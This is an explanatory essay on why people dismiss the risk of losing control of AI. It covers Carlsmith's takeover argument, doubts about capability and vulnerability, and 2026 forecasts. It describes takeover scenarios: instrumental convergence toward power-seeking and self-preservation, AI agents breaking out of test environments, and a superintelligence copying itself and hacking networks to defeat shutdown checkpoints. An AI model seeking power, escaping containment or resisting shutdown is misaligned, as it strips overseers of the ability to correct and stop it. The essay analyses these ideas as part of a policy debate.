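# Why some people dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, and what changes their minds

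## What loss of control means and where people part ways

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that humans can no longer correct, constrain or stop AI systems that act against human interests. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the middle of the twentieth century, but it reached a wide public only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, as did the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

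Experts still disagree widely about the risk. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said in 2024 that AI was 99.9% likely to eliminate humanity within a century. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). Differences in expertise do not explain the disagreement. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fortune (2026) reported that Hinton and Bengio grew steadily more worried after ChatGPT appeared, while LeCun did not.

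The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts, attributes the disagreement to different views about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Someone who dismisses the risk may have any of these in mind, or none. Some of the disagreement is also about what words mean.

### The terms, and a dispute about "control"

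Disempowerment is the lasting, involuntary loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, with extinction as the extreme case. It is worse than loss of control alone, since people might lose control of a system for a week, suffer great harm, and then regain it. AI takeover is disempowerment caused by AI systems seizing power. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

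Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, politics and culture, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people's work, and that this dependence ends if AI does the work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. The end point is a humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the milder version, people stay rich in a booming economy they no longer control, and in the harsher one they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities.

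*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes another slow route, in which many smaller AI-caused harms weaken society until an event triggers a collapse. Both accounts assume that AI will keep improving for a long time, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of them. Unlike takeover stories, both unfold slowly and don't require any person or machine to plan the result.

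"Loss of control" has no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in laws, research papers and policy reports. Some require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. Some treat the loss as close to irreversible, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which, read literally, includes many ordinary malfunctions. Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale from "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe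 as extinction. They propose it partly because people may stop believing in the most severe events if officials raise the alarm over the mildest ones.

Even documents from the same year differ in what they include under loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on the subject to "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine human control, and covers over-reliance on AI in another chapter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both, along with people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

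Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over a machine is worth little unless it helps people get what they want, just as a great harvest is little use to a farmer who cannot cook. By this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it if AI disrupts something they depend on, and systems far short of superintelligence could do that. Chin and colleagues also note the objection that humanity never had control and so has none to lose.

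*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses "loss of control" in an even milder sense, to mean that AI systems hold political power over humanity while perhaps leaving people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The paper does not count this as an existential risk. So one person can call loss of control probable and another can call it absurd, even though they may hardly disagree about the future.

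### Three steps, and the doubts that go with them

For takeover in particular, a cleaner way to locate a disagreement comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025. He was explicit that he meant the scenario people laugh at, a recognisable and probably violent robot rebellion, and not a gradual drift. His argument has three steps:

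1. People might build superintelligent AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans and that are vastly better than humans at nearly every cognitive task.
2. Those agents, once they exist, might be in a position to disempower humanity. It would be an option open to them, whether or not they took it.
3. They might be motivated to take it. "Motivation" here means only the criteria by which a system chooses among its options, and implies nothing about consciousness.

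For the second step, Carlsmith allows for many AI agents, rather than one overpowering the world alone, that compete, trade and form coalitions until humans are locked out. This version is closer to gradual disempowerment than his talk of rebellion suggests.

The main support for the third step is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek power and self-preservation because both help with almost any goal. If the claim is right, an AI system could come into conflict with humans over power even if none of its goals were hostile to them.

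Each step has its own kind of sceptic. Capability doubt is the view that nobody will build AI agents far better than humans at most cognitive work, or not soon enough to matter. Vulnerability doubt is the view that even if such agents are built, they would not be in a position to disempower humanity, perhaps because people would still control the hardware and the off switches. Motivation doubt is the view that AIs able to disempower humanity would not try to. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online forum post, sorts dozens of objections into much the same groups and nicknames them "Fizzlers", "How-skeptics" and "Why-skeptics".

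One person can hold several of these doubts. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems were not smart enough to control humanity, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. On its own, that sounds like capability doubt. But while still at Meta, he had expressed motivation doubt, telling an audience that AI would become smarter than humans and still serve them because intelligence does not bring dominance with it, as The Decoder summarised. A leap in AI capability would answer what he said in Seoul but not his earlier argument.

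Priority doubt is the view that loss of control deserves little attention compared with other harms, whatever its probability. A person can hold it without rejecting any of the three steps. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes today. Someone could accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still hold this view if they thought nothing useful could be done about it yet.

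In practice, people who express priority doubt usually also doubt that the risk is likely. In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned on American television that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI was already doing harm and that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made matters worse. He also told readers that they need not worry about the scenario, which is a judgement about its likelihood. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, similarly told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that talk of it does great damage once it becomes the dominant discourse. To find out how much of the priority doubt is independent of doubt about likelihood, one would have to ask such critics what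 they would say if the probability were higher.

One small group in the forum taxonomy, the "Anthropociders", doesn't fit the scheme. They accept that AI may take over and would welcome it, so they don't dispute any of the three steps. Their disagreement does fit an earlier, longer version of the argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises, and the Anthropociders would reject the last, which is that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

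People who expect governments to ban dangerous AI are hard to classify for a different reason. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive: scientific progress hits a barrier, humanity imposes a ban, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable AI with harmful goals. In the three-step version, the barrier and the ban both make the first step fail. But someone who counts on a ban probably takes the danger very seriously, while someone who counts on a barrier may think the whole subject is a waste of time.

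The scheme also applies only partly to gradual disempowerment. Doubt about capability still matters, because gradual disempowerment requires capable AI. But the third step, doubt about motivation, counts only against takeover even if it is fully justified, because nothing in the account by Kulveit and colleagues depends on an AI system that seeks power. They say outright that making individual systems faithful to their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

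### Supposing the scenario and believing it

Before setting out his argument in a talk, Carlsmith asked for a show of hands on a scale from "this is all silly" to "this is super-serious", and the responses were mixed. The talk's version of the argument has two premises. The first combines the steps about building the agents and about their position, and the second is about their motivation. He said many people leave the discussion at the first premise because they have asked a chatbot to do a simple chore, it has failed, and they cannot see why anyone is discussing world domination.

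Carlsmith called that reaction reasonable, but asked his listeners to keep their attitudes to the two premises separate. A chatbot's failure at a chore is some evidence about how powerful AI will become, but almost none about how a far more powerful system would behave if it could disempower everyone. Listeners who reject the whole argument because they doubt the first premise may never find out what they think about the second. On his account, someone can consistently think the first premise is dumb and admit that the situation would be frightening if it were true, because everyone's safety would then depend on the AI choosing not to disempower them.

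Whether superintelligence will ever arrive is also a separate question from whether humans could contain it, so someone who thinks it never will can still answer the second question.

Taking the scenario seriously can therefore mean supposing it for the sake of argument and reasoning about what would follow, or it can mean coming to think it likely. A structural engineer can work out what a large earthquake would do to a bridge without thinking one is likely. A person's conditional concern is how worried they are once asked to suppose that AI could disempower humanity. It can be high in someone who gives the scenario a one in a thousand chance, and low in someone who expects superintelligence within five years but is confident that it will do as it is told.

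Confusing the two senses harms both sides of the debate. An advocate may hear "yes, that would be terrifying" and think the speaker is persuaded, when the speaker hasn't agreed that it is likely. A sceptic may refuse to consider the hypothetical at all, for fear that doing so would concede the point.

### Two people at one percent

Suppose Ann and Ben each put a probability on the three steps. The figures are invented. The first is the chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, the second is the chance that those agents could disempower humanity if built, and the third is the chance that they would be motivated to do so if they could. The chance that all three hold is the product.

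| | Agents built | In a position, if built | Motivated, if in a position | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at first | 5% | 80% | 25% | 1% |
| Ben at first | 80% | 5% | 25% | 1% |
| Ann after new evidence | 90% | 80% | 25% | 18% |
| Ben after new evidence | 90% | 5% | 25% | about 1.1% |

Ann and Ben disagree about nearly everything except motivation, but a survey that asked only for the total would not show it. Ann thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but would be very dangerous if it were real. Ben fully expects it and thinks humans would stay in control. When strong new evidence raises the first step to 90% for both, Ann's total rises eighteenfold and Ben's barely changes.

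People with the same total can therefore doubt different steps and have different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their overall view. Ann's crux is whether anyone will build such agents, while Ben's is whether humans could hold out against them. If Ben had raised his original 5% on that second step to 80% and changed nothing else, his total would have gone from 1% to 16%. Even a good argument about the pace of AI progress would do little to change his view.

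The example also shows how different supposing something can be from believing it. When asked to suppose that AI agents are already in a position to disempower humanity, both people give a 25% chance that the agents would be motivated to do it. That is 25 times the probability either of them gave the scenario as a whole.

Published estimates have the same structure. In the 2021 report, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the six premises and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare their four routes to survival to coin tosses in which humanity perishes only if every coin lands tails. Someone who gives each route a 90% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, gets a 0.01% chance of destruction. At 50% each, the chance is about 6%, and at 10% each, it is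 about 66%. Moderate differences at each step multiply into very large differences in the result, which may account for some of the distance between people like LeCun and Yampolskiy.

Real changes of mind are messier than these calculations. Ann and Ben revised one number and held the other two fixed, but a single piece of evidence can affect more than one number. If an AI system repeatedly broke out of well-guarded computer networks, that would be evidence of how capable AI is becoming, and Ben would have to reconsider his 5%.

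## The view that AI will not become capable enough

Doubts about AI's capability cover three claims that people often confuse. The first is that machines will never match human intelligence. The second is that they will not do so with present methods, chiefly large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. The third is that human-level AI is too far off to worry about. Someone can hold any one of these without the other two, and a new result can be strong evidence against one while barely affecting the others.

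Few researchers argue that AI will never become capable enough, although some told an interviewer so in 2022. The linguist Emily Bender comes close in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that the field's founders had no grounds for assuming that intelligence is computable. In *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* (2026), Eric Sammons writes in the Catholic magazine *Crisis* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not arrive "any time soon, if ever". AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people across the range of mental work.

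LeCun is not one of them. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he told James Manyika of Google that there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In 2023 he did sound as if he thought that day was too distant to matter. American Affairs' *Common Sense on AI* (2023) recorded him joking that "God-like AI" would have to wait for "Dog-like AI". His main claim in 2026 is about methods.

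### What language models may lack

LeCun's objection starts from the difference between predicting text and predicting video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for the next frame of a video, because there are far too many possible frames and much of their detail cannot be predicted from anything the system has seen. LeCun proposes having the system ignore the details it cannot predict. Physicists do this with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume and leaves out the position of every molecule.

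A system that learned such abstractions could build what LeCun calls a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. The system could then test plans before acting and search for one that reaches its goal. A pure LLM does no such search and just produces one word after another. Developers can train it on experts' answers, but people can ask endlessly many questions. Eventually somebody asks one that the training did not cover, and a system that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid", as LeCun told Manyika.

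LeCun also makes the point with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT Home reported in November 2026. The largest models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At three bytes each, that is less than 100 terabytes, and it includes nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, which adds up to slightly more than 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

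LeCun's calculation shows only that the two amounts of data are similar. His conclusion also depends on the premise that sight provides information about the physical world that text leaves out. Children born blind are a problem for any version of the argument that rests on quantity, because they grow up as intelligent as anyone else while receiving a fraction of the data.

His better evidence is what AI still cannot do. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, but said that nobody had built a robot that can do a job without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere (IT Home, *Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World*, 2026). A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* makes the same distinction, noting that two people can play Othello with pen and paper but cannot do the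 dishes that way.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a long-standing critic of AI hype, agrees in part. She told Benjamin Riley in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026) that coping with novelty requires something like a world model, and that she doesn't think LLMs have that capacity yet. She is agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body.

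Even if LeCun is right about all of this, his argument is mostly about what kind of AI will match humans, and is little help in predicting when. He thinks the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and he founded AMI Labs to look for them by building world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Readers who cite him as grounds for thinking that powerful AI is not coming have misunderstood him, because he is trying to build it.

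### Doubts about scores and about "intelligence"

Mitchell's own case is mainly about measurement. Developers report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) gives several reasons why a high score may mean less than it seems to. The questions may have been in the model's training data. GPT-4, for instance, did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A model may also fail when the wording of a question changes. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a problem about picking kiwis were a bit small. Every model they tested did substantially worse.

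A system can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. One network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant had partly learned to look for a ruler, because doctors had more often put one beside malignant lesions. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about an AI system that could still answer questions about scientific diagrams after the researchers took the diagrams away.

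Even a fairly earned score on a task may be a poor guide to whether AI can do a whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell argues that this is because most jobs are open-ended and have parts that depend on one another, so a machine can beat people at each measurable part and still be unable to do the whole job. The computer Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 led to little progress in other fields, and she asks whether AI's success in mathematics might turn out the same way.

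A more philosophical objection is that intelligence is not a quantity. Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, says the assumption that it is one "has never been earned", and notes that a psychologist admitted in 1923 that intelligence, as then measured, was simply what the tests tested. LeCun makes the related argument that human intelligence "is not general at all", because if it were, a $30 gadget could not beat its owner at chess. If these views are right, dogs, people and superintelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale.

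This objection weakens the argument about loss of control less than it appears to. Carlsmith's first step is about performance on cognitive tasks, and one can consider those tasks individually without assuming that a single quantity underlies them. LeCun's example of the chess gadget even supports the argument, because if human abilities are a bundle of specialised skills, machines could overtake them one by one. The objection is stronger against people who extrapolate from scores on some index to "superintelligence", because they must assume that the index still measures the same thing far beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

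Other skeptics accept the trend in AI progress so far but expect it to slow. Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that learning more gets harder the more one already knows. He knew about AI's latest results in mathematics when he wrote this in September 2026, and opened his column with them.

### Three results from 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that AI only repeats its training data. In the summer of 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In September, as Mukunda notes, OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. Three years earlier, the company had been pleased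 with how its models handled grade-school arithmetic. By July, another AI model had solved the unit distance problem, one of many that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. The model combined two areas of mathematics that people had hardly tried to bring together. The mathematician Steven Strogatz said on Quanta Magazine's podcast that his colleagues would have prized the same step from a human.

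A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, so leaked test questions are not a concern here, but luck is harder to rule out. Strogatz wondered whether a system that has read everything and can search for a great many connections will occasionally hit on a good one. Mitchell thought this plausible and recalled EURISKO, an early discovery program that combined ideas by the hundred and left a human to pick out the few good ones. She did not know how many failed attempts the new model had made before it found the right approach. Even a large number would hardly support the view that AI will not become capable enough, because the model still solved the problem.

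The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly for what LeCun says is missing. It puts the player in small interactive worlds without instructions, where the player has to explore, work out the goal, form an idea of how the world behaves, and plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the worlds and the best models scored under 1%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The 37-point gap between two ways of running the same test lends some support to Mitchell's complaint about measurement, though in this case the standard score understated what the model could do.

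Whether these results refute the claim that present methods cannot make AI capable enough depends largely on what counts as a present method. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Developers now also train their systems with images, human feedback and practice on problems with checkable answers, and some systems generate many attempts and choose the best. LeCun calls these last systems "no longer pure LLMs" and their search "very primitive". His claim about pure text prediction has therefore not been refuted as of 2026, but it applies to a kind of system that the leading companies have stopped building, so it gives little guidance about what they will build next.

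The broader claim that nothing descended from an LLM could do original mathematics or find its way around an unfamiliar environment is now false, and so is the claim that high scores always come from memorised answers. Mitchell's comparison with Deep Blue also looks weaker than it did, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-6 Astra did well at games it had never seen and had to work out for itself. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human-made text and images could get this far.

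Her point about jobs stands, since none of these results involves open-ended work among other people. The robots and self-driving cars have not arrived either. Their absence matters less to doubt about capability than to doubt about vulnerability, because a system could surpass people at research, programming and persuasion without being able to clean a kitchen. Only full success could refute the claim of "never", but each success along the way removes one of the reasons people gave for believing it. Bender's objection to the word "intelligence" would hold even if AI did all the world's cognitive work, but it would then offer no protection against losing control.

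### Whether progress is slowing down

The closest look so far at whether AI progress is flattening comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

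METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The best estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

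Anyone who expected progress to have levelled off by late 2026 was wrong. Mukunda's argument is harder to refute. Each advance may indeed require more research effort than the last, but progress can still speed up if the available effort grows faster than the effort required, and AI that does research adds to the available effort. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR's measurements don't rule out diminishing returns setting in later.

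There are two reasons for caution about the estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much on trust. The estimate also concerns "well-specified tasks", the kind Mitchell thinks benchmarks favour, and a doubling of speed on them is compatible with much slower progress on messy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

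### What people now expect, and how forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. The Institute's demanding definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that did happen, the median expert's date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, while superforecasters' date was 2047.

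These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the expert figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. These estimates are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of separate questions. Someone who accepts them can fairly say that AGI will probably not arrive in the next twenty years, but would find it harder to justify calling it too far away to worry about, since people routinely insure their houses against much smaller risks.

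One question in the same survey offers a small check on the panel's judgement. METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of software task a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was an hour and a half. The Institute asked what it would be by the end of 2026, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

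One benchmark is weak evidence about forecasting in general, but the panel has also moved its longer-term forecasts in the same direction. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040. The superforecasters raised theirs more than the experts did, while the public hardly changed its view.

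Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress, and capability doubters are right to remember it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. More recently, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which follows the published dates of individual forecasters, shows that they moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Between January and April 2026, every one of them who changed their date moved it earlier. People who voiced doubts in 2025 therefore did so while forecasters were also pushing their dates back, and most of these expectations date from before the autumn's results.

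Experts and the public disagree less about AI progress over the next few months than over the years after. In the Institute's survey, their median forecasts of the length of task AI would manage by the end of 2026 were less than half an hour apart. But the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success in 2030, while the public's median was 2037. If this pattern is typical, showing doubters the latest demonstration may do little to change their minds, because they already accept it and question only what comes next. The expert panel includes industry leaders, who have a stake in fast progress, but that can't fully explain the gap, since the superforecasters gave an even earlier date, 2028.

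### Expecting powerful AI without fearing it

Many people who stop doubting that AI will become capable enough still do not worry about losing control of it. LeCun, for example, expects machines to surpass humans at everything, but he told Manyika that "we will still be their boss" and compared the relationship to that of a professor with students cleverer than himself. He told Forlini that the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 had done what their developers asked, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" enclosures rather than weak technology or dangerous motives.

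The Institute's panel shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Superforecasters expected AI to be able to complete long software tasks much sooner than the public did. They were also more optimistic, with 70% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. People who expect AI to become capable sooner are therefore not always more pessimistic about it. These forecasters may not have dismissed the danger, because someone can expect a positive effect overall and still see some risk of catastrophe.

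People can also believe in rapid progress without thinking that present systems are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Some people appear to dismiss the risk without doubting that AI will become capable enough. The clearest evidence is a study in which 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent weeks examining each other's reasons. The economist Ezra Karger described it in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. Yet the sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI would exceed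 human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by the same date, close to the worried group's 88%. Karger warns that the two groups may have pictured different things when they answered.

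## The view that capable AI would leave human power intact

Someone can expect machines to surpass people at nearly everything and still think that people would stay in charge. The most intelligent people alive do not run the world, and prisons hold intelligent prisoners about as well as others. Vulnerability doubt rests on the idea that what anyone can do depends on money, allies, legal rights and access to equipment, and that an AI system starts with only as much of these as people give it. The mathematical results of 2026 do little to weaken this doubt, because proving theorems does not in itself give a machine any of these resources.

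### Switches, supplies and rivals

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, responded to a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then asked whether they wouldn't turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker answered the threat of a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer with "don't build one". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected remarks like these from popular writing and reconstructed them as a single argument, which they call Checkpoints for Intervention.

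Some people argue that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the energy, chips and data centres it runs on, and automated the economy so fully that it no longer needed human labour. Somebody would also have to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare, and people would have to fail to shut it down. On this view, humans can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each step.

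Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie think a superintelligence would see that it depends on people for supplies and would try to preserve them, since humans would be as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. But dependence only gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive and working, not to leave them in power. People depend on wheat and still decide where it grows. Dependence does give people time, because a fully automated economy is a long way off and they would pass many milestones on the way at which they could reconsider.

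An AI system that tried to take power by force would also face governments, armies and companies that do not answer to one another, and people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales points out that even AI systems weaker than the attacker might reduce its advantage over humans. If several advanced systems were competing for power, humans might ally with some against the others. An AI system that foresaw all this might prefer to trade with humans rather than fight them.

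### Slow adoption, and limits outside the machine

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the most developed version of vulnerability doubt. The two Princeton computer scientists count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial. They split intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Roughly, capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is what it can bring about in the world. Their essay includes a diagram of two ways to think about this, and dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, takes that contrast to be the heart of the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, and look for ways to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how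 much power a capable system gets, and they look to these for safety.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up from September 2025, divides the process by which AI affects society into four stages. Developers build a model, then turn it into products. Users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

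Narayanan and Kapoor give figures on how slow the later stages can be. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are old by the standards of AI. They also report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI made the choice for users, with GPT-5 selecting between models automatically.

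Slow adoption matters for safety because AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene between an invention and its consequences. But in their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor rest the case for safety mainly on a separate claim, and they grant that readers can accept one without the other. They claim that people can control AI without aligning it, by limiting what a system can do whatever its goals are, and they say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 cast some doubt on that. If LeCun is right to blame the enclosures, better ones may well be easy to build, but people would still have to use them.

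None of this assumes that AI will stay weak. In slides on the essay, Narayanan predicts that most human work will become specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, a change he compares to the industrial revolution. In a forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one reader took the view to include AI making most of a chief executive's decisions, and asked whether "normal" was still the right word. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is not obvious what they would do if AI took that over too.

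Narayanan and Kapoor also warn readers against changing their views in response to AI news. They think impacts will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make their position more or less convincing. Their position is therefore harder to change than doubt about AI's capabilities, and a demonstration of what AI can do will not change it.

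### Power that no single AI holds

Swoboda and colleagues accept that the checkpoints exist but doubt they would work. They argue that once a superintelligence was running, it could make money on financial markets, sway the public with persuasive material, and break into government and military networks through flaws nobody had found. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, so shutting down one would achieve little.

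Much of Swoboda and colleagues' argument follows from their definition of superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. Such a system would by definition be hard for the people controlling it to outwit. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that if AI is deeply embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications, shutting it down would itself disrupt society. This argument doesn't require AI to outwit anyone. A government might choose not to shut AI down even if it could, just as it can close its country's banks but has strong reasons not to.

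They find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system in time and agree to hold back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where one of the paper's authors works, called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory joined. The Checkpoints argument concludes that humans are able to prevent disaster, but they could still fail to do so. By 2023 Schmidt himself was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of people misusing it.

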